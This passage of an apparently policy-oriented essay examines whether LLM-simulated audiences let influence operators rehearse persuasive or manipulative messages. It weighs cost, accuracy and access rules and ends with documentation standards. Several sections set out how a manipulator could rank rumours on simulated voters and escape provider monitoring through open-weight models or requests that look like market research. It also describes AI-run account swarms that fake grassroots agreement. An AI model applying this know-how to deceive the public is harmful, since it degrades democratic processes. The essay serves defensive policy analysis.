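| 0.53 | 1.3 | 100,000 | $250,000 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | About 440,000 | $1.1 million |

The simulation itself costs very little. At the June 2025 prices that Larooij and Törnberg used, showing each of 100 drafts to 1,000 simulated readers would cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model.

The table makes a weak simulator look more valuable than it is, because a campaigner doesn't have to test 100 drafts. Testing ten drafts on 300 people each also gains about 0.5 points, for $7,500. A simulator with r = 0.2 would therefore save a manipulator a few thousand dollars, while one with r = 0.8 would provide a gain that few manipulators could afford to get by testing on people.

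The gain also depends on how much messages really differ. Hewitt and colleagues analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns, all on the Democratic side, tested 617 video advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The first two columns of numbers below are their estimates for vote choice, in percentage points, and the last two are the formula's results for 100 drafts.

| Elections | Average effect of an ad | σ | Gain if r = 0.2 | Gain if r = 0.8 |
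|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly Congress and state offices | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 2020, offices below president | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.6 |

These effects were measured by what people answered immediately after watching, and Hewitt and colleagues expect them to be much smaller in a real campaign. Still, a gain of a fraction of a point could decide a very close election. A manipulator's σ might be larger than a campaign's because someone willing to lie can choose from a wider range of messages, but these data can't show how much larger.

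The formula also requires r to be as high among the top drafts as in the rest of the list. If a simulator overrates alarming messages, for instance, they will fill the top of its ranking and the campaigner will gain less than the formula predicts.

### How good guesswork is

A simulator wouldn't have to be very accurate to improve on guesswork. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants rate the advertisements on features that theorists and consultants consider important, such as tone, emotion and who delivers the message. In 39 comparisons, only one feature had a consistent, statistically significant effect across types of election. In 2020, "pushier" advertisements did more to improve opinions of a candidate, but even they didn't consistently win more votes.

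People are also bad at predicting which interventions will work outside politics. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) compared many ways of getting people to exercise. About 45% of them increased weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%, and the best offered tiny rewards for coming back after a missed workout. Impartial judges failed to predict which would work best.

Rules of thumb about AI persuasion may be no more reliable. In one analysis in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), people's attitudes shifted more when the AI used a call to action and less when it framed its case as an argument. Naming sources and giving numbers had almost no association with attitude change. These are only correlations, and a model may use a call to action only with people who already seem receptive, so copying the tactic might not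 produce the same effect.

Simulators seem to do better than this. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, the final version of the study of 70 survey experiments, the model roughly matched pooled expert forecasts. A manipulator working alone could hardly obtain such forecasts.

*Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* makes a similar argument from a much weaker result. Its agents predicted how Serbian participants would react to social media posts, and scored 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper warns that someone who ran thousands of such agents could gain a useful ability without training data or much expertise. I'm less sure that running thousands would help, because agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. The low cost is a better reason to worry, since even a small improvement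 on guesswork is worth having when it is nearly free.

### Whether the ranking holds for real people

Apart from El and Zou's test with product descriptions, the best evidence on this is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 people talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues.

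One of their methods resembles rehearsal. They trained a "reward model" to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised persuasion by about 2.3 percentage points on average, which is good evidence that software can pick out political text that real people find more persuasive.

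However, the reward model was trained on tens of thousands of conversations with people who reported their opinions before and after. A simulated audience that has never been checked against such data could predict much less accurately. To get a predictor this good, a manipulator would first have to persuade a lot of real people, or obtain a predictor that someone else had trained. A published reward model of this kind might therefore be more useful to a manipulator than a published simulated town.

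The ranking is less likely to hold for unusual tactics than for ordinary arguments. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) tested models that predict human behaviour from written descriptions of experiments. In new conditions, the predictions were sometimes wildly wrong, even reversing the true relationship, and standard checks had not revealed the problem. A tactic such as faking a local protest movement probably differs more from the experiments in a model's training data than a paragraph about taxes does.

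### Testing on real people instead

Ordinary campaigns already test their messages on people. Swayable, the company that ran the experiments in Hewitt and colleagues' archive, tested advertisements for Democrats in 20 of the 36 closest House races before the 2022 election. According to Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, in 2025 it did so for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts.

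Hewitt and colleagues estimated what such tests are worth by simulating a typical Senate race with ordinary statistics. Without testing, a campaign with $1 million to spend on advertising would win about 5,000 votes, and testing added 1,581. With $5 million, it would win about 25,000, and testing added 15,197. Several of them work or have worked for Swayable, which sells these tests, but the general result that testing adds more votes for larger campaigns follows from the fact that advertisements differ in effect and a larger campaign shows the one that tests best to more people.

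Cheap simulation could reduce the advantage rich campaigns get from testing, but mainly for text. Making 100 video advertisements at about $15,000 each would cost $1.5 million, six times as much as testing each one on 1,000 people. A language model can write 100 posts for almost nothing, so testing is the main expense.

**Secrecy.** A survey company hired to test a message may refuse the job, keep records or recognise the message when it appears online later, and respondents may talk. But a manipulator can also test a message by posting it from a disposable account, and the Chinese operators who claimed more than 50,000 posts don't seem to have worried about exposing weak material. Secrecy matters more for something like a forged document, which loses most of its usefulness once people know about it. A simulation is fully private only if the operator runs an open-weight model on their own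 machines, since a company that hosts a model can examine how people use it.

A simulator can return a ranking within minutes, while an online survey usually takes hours or days. This speed matters most to a manipulator just after an unexpected event, when people are still forming opinions. But simulators are also least accurate then, as Verasight's question about Venezuela showed.

**Rare audiences.** Testing 100 drafts on 1,000 different people each would require about one in seven residents of Luxembourg. A simulator has no such limit, but it models small groups less accurately. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, before fine-tuning, Llama's replies scored 0.053 in English and 0.007 in Luxembourgish for word sequences shared with the real replies. Bickley expects similar trouble with marginalised communities and other groups that are poorly represented online.

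A manipulator can't run a live test on prominent people, so simulation may add more for them than for ordinary voters. Congress, for example, has only 535 members, too few for a test with 1,000 people, but most of them have left a long public record that could go into a persona. Nobody has shown that such personas predict how a politician reacts to a message, and the poor results for individuals in the Columbia mega-study are a reason for doubt.

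Some tactics would do their damage during a live test and alert the authorities, such as a false report on election morning that polling stations have closed. A simulator is the only way to practise them, but its predictions for such tactics are unreliable, and the operator can't find out in advance whether they're wrong. The rehearsal could still lead to harm, because an operator who expected mild confusion could cause a panic.

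Live tests may become less reliable. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on the survey platform Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. This suggests that many of them used a chatbot, though it doesn't prove it. If AI writes the answers, a campaigner who pays to test messages on real people is unknowingly testing them on a simulated audience.

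A campaigner could also use a simulator to cut 100 drafts to ten and then test those ten on people. For anyone who can run a small live test, the benefit of simulation is therefore saving the cost of a larger one. Simulation helps most when someone can't run any live test.

### Whether manipulators lack good messages

The measured effects of past influence campaigns are small, and poor wording doesn't seem to be the main reason. In 2023, Eady and colleagues matched Americans' survey answers to the posts in their Twitter feeds to study the Russian Internet Research Agency's campaign during the 2016 election. One percent of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the agency's accounts, and exposures were concentrated among strong Republicans. Users saw far more posts from American politicians and news media than from those accounts. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between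 exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

That study covered one platform, couldn't rule out small effects, and didn't examine Russia's leaks of stolen emails. But it found that most people never saw the campaign and that those who saw it most were already on the side it favoured, which better wording would hardly fix.

The Rybar posts that OpenAI investigated show how much reach matters. One had 150,000 views and another had 57. If a message persuaded 2% of the people who saw it, the first post would persuade 3,000 people and the second about one. Rehearsal might double that rate, but the second post would still persuade only about two people.

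Persuasive text was easy to produce before simulated audiences existed. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports three experiments with 4,829 people, in which AI-written messages changed attitudes about as much as messages by ordinary people did. Wack and colleagues found in 2025 that a Russian-linked propaganda site published more articles after it started using generative AI, and that the articles stayed about as persuasive as before. Rehearsing messages on a simulated audience doesn't provide that increase in output.

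Tailoring messages to individuals, the most obvious use for a digital twin, also seems to add little. Argyle (2025) tested four types of AI persuasion, including customised messages and interactive conversation. All four changed attitudes, but none did much better than a single generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that training and prompting mattered much more than personalisation or model size, as Beckwith summarises in *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*. If this also holds for covert campaigns, a manipulator only needs a simulator that predicts the average reader.

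A conversation with an AI can have a larger effect than an advertisement. In an experiment with more than 2,000 people, about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). The technology is also widely available, since developers can fine-tune very small models to be as persuasive as huge commercial ones (University of Oxford, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, 2025). But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and a manipulator would first have to get strangers to spend six minutes with one, so attention is again the scarce resource.

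AI could change that. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026) warns of large groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, join real communities and create a false impression that many people agree. Olejnik and colleagues add that real people may lend their accounts to a campaign and post what a central AI writes for them. Both tactics would help a manipulator reach more people, which would make better messages more useful.

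A swarm would also make rehearsal less necessary, because its accounts could test thousands of variants on real people and spread the successful ones. Real responses give better information than simulated ones. Rehearsal would still be useful for choosing the opening messages, and for an operator who can't risk losing accounts on failed experiments.

Rehearsal could increase reach directly if the operator uses it to find the posts that people are most likely to share. A few posts spread much further than the rest, so the operator could gain more from predicting sharing than from predicting persuasion. I think this is the best reason to think that messages may matter. However, the evidence that simulators can predict sharing is weak, because nobody has shown that OASIS can pick which of several versions of a post will spread furthest.

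The claim that manipulators lack good messages looks mostly false for the covert operators known from public reports. It is more plausible for those who already have an audience, such as state broadcasters or popular influencers working for them. Many of these could afford live tests, so rehearsal would help them most when they need secrecy or have no time for a survey.

### Whether defenders gain as much

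The selection formula is the same for a health agency as for a manipulator. Han et al. (2026) tested whether language models, including digital twins, could predict how 301 young adult smokers would rate messages meant to help them quit. The ratings measure how effective the smokers thought the messages were, not whether anyone stopped smoking. But an agency that could predict these ratings well could write better messages for each smoker without asking everyone to rate hundreds of drafts.

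Defenders often reach more people than manipulators do. Suppose a simulator helps an agency make a vaccination message more persuasive by half a percentage point. If the agency sends it to five million people, it persuades 25,000 more of them. A manipulator who gains two percentage points but reaches 100,000 people persuades 2,000 more.

On the other hand, the agency could have found a better message without a simulator by openly testing leaflets on volunteers. The simulator mostly saves money and time. The saved time could matter when a rumour is spreading and a correction has to go out the same day, although the simulator may not know about the event behind the rumour.

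Defenders also have fewer messages to choose from, because theirs have to be true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. If the most persuasive drafts are often false, an honest agency would have to reject many of the simulator's top-ranked messages that a manipulator could use. The manipulator would then gain more than the agency from the same simulator and the same reach.

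## Rules on access and use

If a manipulator can gain as much from a simulator as a health agency can, one response is to let the agency use it and bar the manipulator. A rule could restrict four things.

| What to restrict | Who can restrict it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | The company that runs it | OpenAI closes the account of someone planning an influence campaign |
| The simulator code | Its developers | A research team shares a campaign simulator only with defenders it knows |
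| The human data behind the agents | Whoever collected it | Stanford keeps its interview transcripts on its own server |
| The purpose | Governments, or companies through their terms of use | A law bans parties from rehearsing disinformation |

Restricting access to the model, code or data can prevent someone from rehearsing a harmful plan in simulation, but it also shuts out people with good reasons to run one. Rules on what the simulator may be used for keep it available to those people, but someone has to check what each user is doing with it.

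### Earlier attempts to control access

AI developers have argued about whether to restrict access to their models since before generative agents existed. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, partly because people might use it to write fake news. It released larger versions in stages while researchers studied the risks, and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had already trained and published a similar model. Staged release delayed wider access for a while, but nobody can withdraw a model once it is public.

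Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, argued in 2022 for structured access as an alternative to releasing copies of a model. The developer keeps the model on its own computers, and people use it through an interface that lets the developer limit, record or refuse their requests. If people misuse the model, the developer can tighten the limits, which it can't do for copies it has already released.

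### The Stanford agent bank

The Stanford interview study applied the same idea to digital twins. In a supplement to the paper's first version, from November 2024, Park and colleagues call their collection of 1,052 twins an "agent bank" and set out a two-tier plan for sharing it. Under the plan, the transcripts stay on a Stanford server. Researchers send questions to the server and get the twins' answers back without seeing the interviews.

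| | Open tier | Restricted tier |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Fixed ones, such as the surveys and experiments in the study | Any question the researcher writes |
| Answers | Combined for a group | Separate for each twin |
| Users | Academics who sign a usage agreement | Researchers whose project the team has reviewed and approved |

Only academics can use the open tier. They can choose which part of the population to ask about and suggest new questions for the team to review. Applicants for the restricted tier must explain their project's purpose and how it might harm the people in the bank.

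The team spent more than six months working on the consent procedure with Stanford's ethics board. The team told participants that it would replace their names with pseudonyms, but that their details might still leak and future models might infer more about them than current ones can. Participants can withdraw at any time, and for 25 years the team will do its best to honour requests to delete their data. Keeping the transcripts on one server makes these requests easier to honour, because other researchers have no copies to delete.

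The plan also includes an audit log of how researchers use the bank. *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, a January 2025 article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reported that the team had set up a log for every agent so that participants could see what their agents were doing. Four months later, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief by Park, Zou and colleagues (2025), said only that the team had proposed the log. It's therefore unclear whether participants have ever been able to look at one.

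These safeguards were designed to protect privacy. The main risks identified in the plan are that transcripts could leak, that someone could identify a participant through probing questions, and that someone could make a twin say something defamatory and attribute it to the real person. A rehearsal need not involve any of these, so the safeguards vary more in how well they work against it.

| Safeguard | What it does for participants | What it does against a rehearsal |
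|---|---|---|
| Combined answers | Hides what each twin said | Very little, because a campaigner mostly wants a group's average reaction |
| Fixed tasks | Prevents probing questions | A lot, because a campaigner can't submit a new slogan |
| Academic users only | Keeps out commercial users | Keeps out campaigners who can't pass as academics |
| Withdrawal | Lets a person leave | Almost nothing, because the other twins remain |
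| Audit log | Can show how researchers used a twin | Could expose a rehearsal, if someone checks for signs such as 50 versions of one rumour |

If reviewers for the restricted tier consider only harm to participants, they could approve a project that endangers other people. For example, an applicant might want to find out which of 50 vaccine rumours frightens parents most, which wouldn't expose or harm anyone in the bank. Adding a question about harm to everyone else would be an easy improvement.

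Limiting users to fixed tasks and returning only combined answers both protect privacy, but the fixed tasks do more to prevent rehearsal. If a company copied the Stanford plan but let clients submit any message and returned only averages, it would protect its participants' privacy while still giving campaigners everything they need to rehearse.

### What closed data costs

Closed data also makes a study hard to check. Peng and colleagues call the lack of public Stanford data "a significant hurdle" to understanding digital twins. Outsiders couldn't tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. When Park and colleagues removed 27 overlapping questions, the accuracy of the interview twins on Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 72.4% to 69.4%, a modest drop that researchers without access to the data couldn't have measured themselves.

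The Columbia team published its data and code. By the time of the mega-study, people had downloaded the original Twin-2K-500 dataset about 15,000 times. Zhang and Ma used it to study how twins answer psychological tests, and Ahn and colleagues used it to show that a twin adds little beyond the average human answer. Findings like these are the main argument for openness, because people who build or sell twins have less reason to look for such results.

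The mega-study needed more than public data. Peng and colleagues had to invite the original participants back to answer new questions, and the participants' Prolific identifiers made this most demanding test possible. They withhold those identifiers for privacy, so other researchers can reanalyse the answers in the open dataset but can't run new studies on the same people.

The Stanford data is less closed than it was. In the newest version of the study, Park and colleagues have published their code, questionnaires and combined results, and academics can apply for the participants' de-identified survey answers and the twins' answers to the same questions. That's enough to recalculate most of the scores. The transcripts remain closed, so outsiders can't check whether a particular interview revealed a survey answer. The interview script can't be used to check this either, because the AI interviewer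 improvised follow-up questions.

Some checks don't require releasing the transcripts. The 2024 plan suggests that the server could report a new model's accuracy while showing only combined results. Stanford could also let an independent auditor read a sample of interviews under a confidentiality agreement. Neither would be as good as full access, but together they would address most of the Columbia team's objection.

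Manipulators can also download Twin-2K-500. So far this risk seems small compared with the benefit of outside checks, because the answers of twins built from the dataset were only weakly correlated with those of the people they represented. This assessment would change if someone published data that made twins much better at predicting reactions to messages.

### Which components are still scarce

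An access rule does little to stop a manipulator who already has the restricted component or can easily replace it. This is largely the case for simulator code. OASIS is open source, and both IO Factory and MiroFish run on it. Existing copies would still work if its developers withdrew it. Developers can withhold a new simulator, but a capable programmer can learn much of what to build from a detailed paper. Olejnik and colleagues, for example, describe the ten phases of their simulated campaign, from reconnaissance to evaluation, and the conditions for moving from each phase to the next.

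Suitable models aren't scarce either. IO Factory ran on the open-weight Gemma 4 31B, and in preliminary runs it also worked with models from the Qwen and GLM families. A campaigner who lost access to one model could switch to another, though Olejnik and colleagues warn that a different model may produce different narratives and posts.

Small models are enough for some tasks. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* fine-tuned three models with 8 billion parameters on the replies of 3,800 users per language, using a single graphics processor. The models' scores for word sequences shared with the real English replies ranged from 0.038 to 0.053 before training and from 0.081 to 0.083 afterwards. The paper recommends that researchers working in English put more effort into their data than into choosing a model, and warns that people with few resources could use the same approach for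 manipulation. With scores this low, the models can hardly be called effective, and imitating a reply isn't the same as predicting whether a message will persuade. Still, blocking one of these models would achieve very little, because the other two score almost the same after training.

Rich human data is scarcer, but an organisation with some money can collect its own. Park and colleagues have published the code for their AI interviewer, and they paid each participant $60 for the two-hour interview and the first round of surveys. At that rate, 1,000 interviews would cost $60,000, plus recruitment fees. Testing 100 drafts on 1,000 people each would cost about $250,000. The interviews could also be reused in later campaigns until they became outdated. Public posts would cost even less to collect. Restricting access to the Stanford transcripts is worthwhile for the participants' sake, but it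 wouldn't stop a state or a large company from building something similar.

Records of how particular messages changed people's opinions are probably the best target for access rules, because they cannot be scraped from public profiles and so are harder for a campaigner to get. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, used such records to train a reward model that picked persuasive replies. The same rules should cover any model trained on these records, since publishing the model would give others much of the data's value.

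Live platform data is scarce because only the platform has the full record of who follows whom, what each user saw in their feed and what they did next. Olejnik and colleagues say that restricted and fragmented access makes it hard for researchers, journalists and civil-society groups to see a whole manipulation campaign. Manipulators face the same restrictions, but they can at least see how their own accounts perform.

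Restricting everyone's access to platform data could therefore hurt defenders more than attackers. The European Union has chosen something closer to structured access. Since October 2025, the Digital Services Act has let vetted researchers apply for non-public data from the largest platforms. A covert operator would struggle to pass the vetting, although someone who got the data honestly could still misuse or leak it.

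### What model providers forbid

Rules on what simulators may be used for don't depend on any component being scarce. In their policy brief, Park and colleagues urge policymakers to consider "bright-line rules" on how agents may be used to simulate people, but they don't say what those rules should be. They also suggest making safeguards such as consent and auditing a condition of research grants. This would be easy to introduce, but it would mostly bind university laboratories, which already answer to ethics boards, and would not reach companies that sell simulated voters without grant funding.

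The companies that run the models already have their own rules. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. On its face, this bars an honest party from testing a slogan on simulated voters, as well as a foreign agency from testing a lie. The ban applies even if no real voter sees the slogan, because it restricts what a customer uses the service for.

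In September 2025, Anthropic dropped its broad ban on campaign and lobbying content. It now forbids uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. This narrower rule fits the danger better. Rehearsing a fake grassroots movement would clearly break it, while testing an honest leaflet on a general simulated audience probably wouldn't. It's harder to say whether simulating the swing voters of one district counts as targeting them.

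Both sets of rules are difficult to enforce against rehearsal. A provider might see thousands of requests that each describe a person, show a message and ask how that person would react, but a health agency testing a leaflet would send much the same requests. If the message is an obvious lie, the model or a monitoring system may detect it, but a misleading message made of true statements looks like ordinary market research. Providers could ask customers who simulate large populations to say who they are and what the simulation is for. Some would lie, but their false answers would be on record, and the provider could compare them with the simulations they ran.

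None of this helps when the model runs on the manipulator's own machine. Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people use the model for. Earlier Gemma models came with a list of prohibited uses, but Google can't easily enforce such a list when it can't see what users are doing. Even on a monitored service, a refusal may not stop a campaign, as the campaign against Sanae Takaichi showed.

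### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has two provisions that seem relevant. The first has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if they impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

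A rehearsal alone probably falls outside this ban, because simulated parents aren't legal persons and frightening them doesn't distort any real person's decisions. The ban could apply if AI-run accounts later used the winning rumour on real parents. If the operator's staff posted it by hand, it would be harder to argue that an AI system had manipulated anyone, even though a simulator had selected the words.

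The Act also classifies as high-risk any AI system intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. High-risk systems are allowed, but their providers must manage risks, document how the systems work and build in logging and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category to December 2027 at the latest.

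The EU AI Act's election category leaves out systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for organising or optimising a campaign "from an administrative or logistical point of view". A simulator used to rehearse campaign messages produces a ranking that only campaign staff see, so its maker could claim this exception. A regulator could reply that choosing the most persuasive lie is neither administration nor logistics. The regulator would have a stronger case against a system that also writes the messages, because voters eventually read them. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a company selling simulated voters can't be sure whether the exception covers its product.

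Two other exclusions are clearer. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover a European army's use of a system like Aptima's to rehearse an information operation. It also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. This exclusion covers simulators like IO Factory as research tools, but it no longer applies if someone uses the same software to run a campaign.

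The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, defines political advertising to include preparing a message as well as publishing it. A company that a party pays to test drafts on simulated voters could therefore be providing a political advertising service. If so, it would have to record what it did, for whom and at what price, and keep the records for seven years. If the party published only one of ten drafts, the work on that draft would still count, though the party might argue that the other nine never became advertisements.

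The regulation also limits the use of personal data to target online political advertisements. Generally, the advertiser must have collected the data from the person concerned, with explicit consent to use it for political advertising. These limits apply to choosing who receives an advertisement, so a campaigner who builds a simulated audience from voters' profiles, uses it to pick a message and then shows that message to everybody hasn't targeted anyone. Data protection law may still apply to the profiles.

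These rules work best on campaigns that operate openly. A registered party has accounts, suppliers and a reputation, so a duty to keep records may be enough to make it careful. A covert operator won't declare a sponsor or hire a company that keeps invoices for seven years. The regulation also bars most non-EU sponsors from buying political advertising services in the EU during the three months before an election, but a foreign agency with its own fake accounts and an open-weight model doesn't need those services.

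A private rehearsal could be used as evidence in court after the campaign has reached the public. The AI Act's ban covers systems whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour, and objectives are usually hard to prove. Logs showing that an operator tested 50 rumours on simulated parents and chose the most frightening would be good evidence of what the operator was trying to do.

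## Documentation of simulators

A court can use a simulator's logs only if somebody kept them. Records are also useful before any trial, because honest users make mistakes. Suppose a health department relies on a simulation that badly underestimates how many parents will refuse a vaccine. If the developers have published how they tested the simulator, an outsider might catch the error in time. If nobody catches it, a record of who commissioned and approved the simulation shows who is responsible. A list of past uses could also show that someone had tested rumours on the same simulated parents.

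### Reports that grow with use

Luo and colleagues want developers to publish "simulation development and deployment reports". The idea comes partly from model cards, which describe how well a machine-learning model performs, and datasheets, which describe where a dataset came from. Each report would answer these questions:

- Who built the simulation, how did they build it, and whom did they consult?
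- How did they validate it, and why is that enough to show that it represents the population accurately?
- Who should interpret the results, and how should people use them?
- How have people used it so far, and what went well or badly?

Developers would have to keep updating the report, because people find new uses for a simulator. A city might build one to plan bus routes and later use it to decide which clinics to close. The simulator's success in planning bus routes would be little evidence that it can predict the effects of closing a clinic.

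Luo and colleagues worry that the developer, the agency that commissioned the simulation and the policymaker will blame each other for a bad decision. American discrimination law does little to help people harmed by a decision they can't trace to anyone. The official record should therefore name whoever commissioned the simulation, chose the scenarios and validated the results. Luo and colleagues also want someone other than the commissioning party to control validation. This independence may matter more than the report, since a developer could answer every question in the report truthfully and still have chosen tests that made the simulator look good.

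They expect governments to adopt simulators slowly, which would keep the community small enough for voluntary guidelines to work. But the research field is no longer small. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March returned 4,200 results for 2026 alone, and describes the field as growing too fast for common standards to spread.

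### The ODD protocol and its extension

Researchers who build rule-based models already have a standard format, called ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details). They introduced it in 2006 and revised it in 2010 and again in 2020, when Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, set out the current version. A reader should be able to rebuild the model from the description alone. Schelling's segregation model would fit into its seven elements like this:

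| Element | Schelling's model |
|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | To show how mild preferences can produce sharp segregation |
| Entities, state variables and scales | Agents from two groups, each on one square of a grid |
| Process overview and scheduling | In each round, every unhappy agent moves |
| Design concepts | Segregation emerges from the moves, and no rule specifies it |
| Initialisation | The program scatters the agents at random |
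| Input data | None |
| Submodels | An agent is unhappy if under a third of its neighbours are from its own group, and it moves to a random empty square |

Many ODD descriptions are too incomplete to rebuild the model. Grimm and colleagues think modellers tend to describe the model they have in mind, and suggest the motto "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does." A typical description takes five to ten pages, so authors often put it in a supplement, where reviewers may not read it carefully.

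The "submodels" element of ODD is the difficult one for generative agents. One sentence is enough to specify how Schelling's agents behave, but a generative agent's behaviour depends on the language model version, the exact prompt, how the program turns memories into text, the sampling settings that control randomness, and the code that converts the reply into an action. ODD has no standard place for these details.

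*ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) adds five blocks to the ODD format. They cover the agent's memory and possible actions, its persona, the model and its settings, each type of call to the model, and validation. The block on calls is the most detailed and includes the full text of the fixed instructions, the order of the prompt's parts, and what the program does when it can't read a reply.

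To show why such details matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt the experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which agents settle on a letter. They used 24 agents, two letters and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ran each version 20 times. In the main version, seven runs settled on M. When they changed details such as the layout of the agents' memories and the pairing of agents, between six and 11 runs settled on M, differences that chance could explain. The original prompt asks the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. When they changed only this instruction, to address the model as the player, all 20 runs settled on M, in about five rounds instead of 16.

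This instruction appears in the original paper, but a reader could easily miss it. A standard place for it would presumably help, though Downes and colleagues haven't yet tested whether readers rebuild simulations more accurately with their format. They used a different model and settings from Ashery and colleagues, so the result doesn't show that the original finding was fragile.

Downes and colleagues also reviewed 28 published simulations, and none fully specified its main call to the model. At least some detail was missing for 77% of the items on how the program builds prompts and handles replies. OASIS had the lowest score for its main call, 0.12 out of 2, which is surprising because it is open source and the review counted linked code as well as the paper. One person did all the scoring, so a second reader might score particular papers differently.

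The new blocks have no item for data leakage, which critics raised as an objection to the letter experiment. A report should therefore give the end date of the training data and the date the human results became public, and describe any test for memorisation. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) fills in GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist for behavioural science, and as part of this provides its "recall probes", which presumably test for memorisation. It also warns that the model behind a provider's label may change over time. If it does, nobody can repeat the study, even from a perfect description.

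### Starting with the conclusion

Even a complete technical description doesn't show which uses a simulator is suited to. Zhang and Ma end their study of digital twins with nine recommendations, and the first is to state the intended inference before generating any data. Using twins to get ideas for survey questions requires only modest evidence that they resemble people, but replacing the survey with them requires showing that their answers measure the same thing as people's answers. Later recommendations include naming the level at which twins match people, checking that the prompt doesn't contain the answer, and repeating the tests on every population and task that the claim covers.

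Stating the inference first also makes it harder for researchers to choose a claim afterwards that fits the best comparison. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) addresses the related problem of selective reporting by recommending that researchers summarise the other models, prompts and settings they tried. If a team tries 20 prompts and reports only the one that best matched the human data, readers will think the simulator is more accurate than it is.

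The claim should also hold under changes that ought to make no difference. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, the cooperation rate of GPT-5.2 agents was 76 percentage points lower when their personas were written as bullet lists than when the same content was written as a paragraph. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the format changed the rate by about one point. The paper proposes an "audit card" on which researchers state their claim, choose which changes to test, report the results and then narrow the claim to fit them.

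Researchers also often leave out whom the agents represent. *Whose Personae* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) reviewed 63 studies that used personas. Only 35% discussed whether the personas were representative, and 43% had no target more specific than the general population.

### A worked example

Suppose the health department of Eastmere, an invented town, has 20 drafts of a leaflet about flu vaccination and wants a simulator to help it choose. With invented figures, the main part of the report might look like this:

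| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What will the department conclude from the results? | Which four drafts to test on residents |
| Who is responsible? | The department commissioned the simulator, a contractor built it, and a university team chose and ran the tests |
| Whom do the agents represent? | 1,000 adults in Eastmere who answered a survey and agreed to this use. Only 14 are over 85 |
| Which model do they run on? | An open-weight model whose training data ended in March 2026. The exact version and settings are attached |
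| What is in the prompt? | A resident's survey answers, written as a paragraph, and one leaflet. The model predicts the resident's response as an outside observer. The full text is attached |
| What happens to unreadable replies? | The program asks once more, then leaves the agent out. This happened to 0.8% of agents |
| How accurate is it? | The team used 30 older leaflets whose effects the department had measured across the region but never published. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.70). Predicted effects were about three times too large |
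| Do small changes matter? | Three of the top four drafts stayed there when the team rewrote the personas as lists, and three when it switched models |

A second table would list the uses that people are likely to think of, including ones the developers advise against.

| Use | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting 20 drafts to four before a test on residents | Validated | The test on 30 leaflets, though it leaves much uncertainty |
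| Choosing the final leaflet without that test | Not validated | A correlation of 0.45 is too low to identify the best draft reliably |
| Estimating how many residents will refuse the vaccine | Failed | 6% of agents refused, compared with 31% of residents in the survey |
| Predicting how a rumour would spread | Not tested | Each agent reads the leaflet alone |
| Finding messages that put people off vaccination | Forbidden | The contract bans it, and the university team checks the log every month |

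Suppose the department later orders enough vaccine for 94% of the town because only 6% of the agents refused. The report wouldn't have prevented the mistake, but anyone who read it would see that this estimate had failed its test, so the department couldn't plausibly blame the contractor.

The log would record the date and purpose of each run, the person responsible and the messages tested. The people who run the simulations shouldn't be able to edit the log.

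The entry on consent matters because people who answer a survey may not expect to be simulated as agents. *Code in Action*, guidance from the Insights Association, a market-research trade body, advises researchers to tell participants clearly if their data may be used in a simulation.

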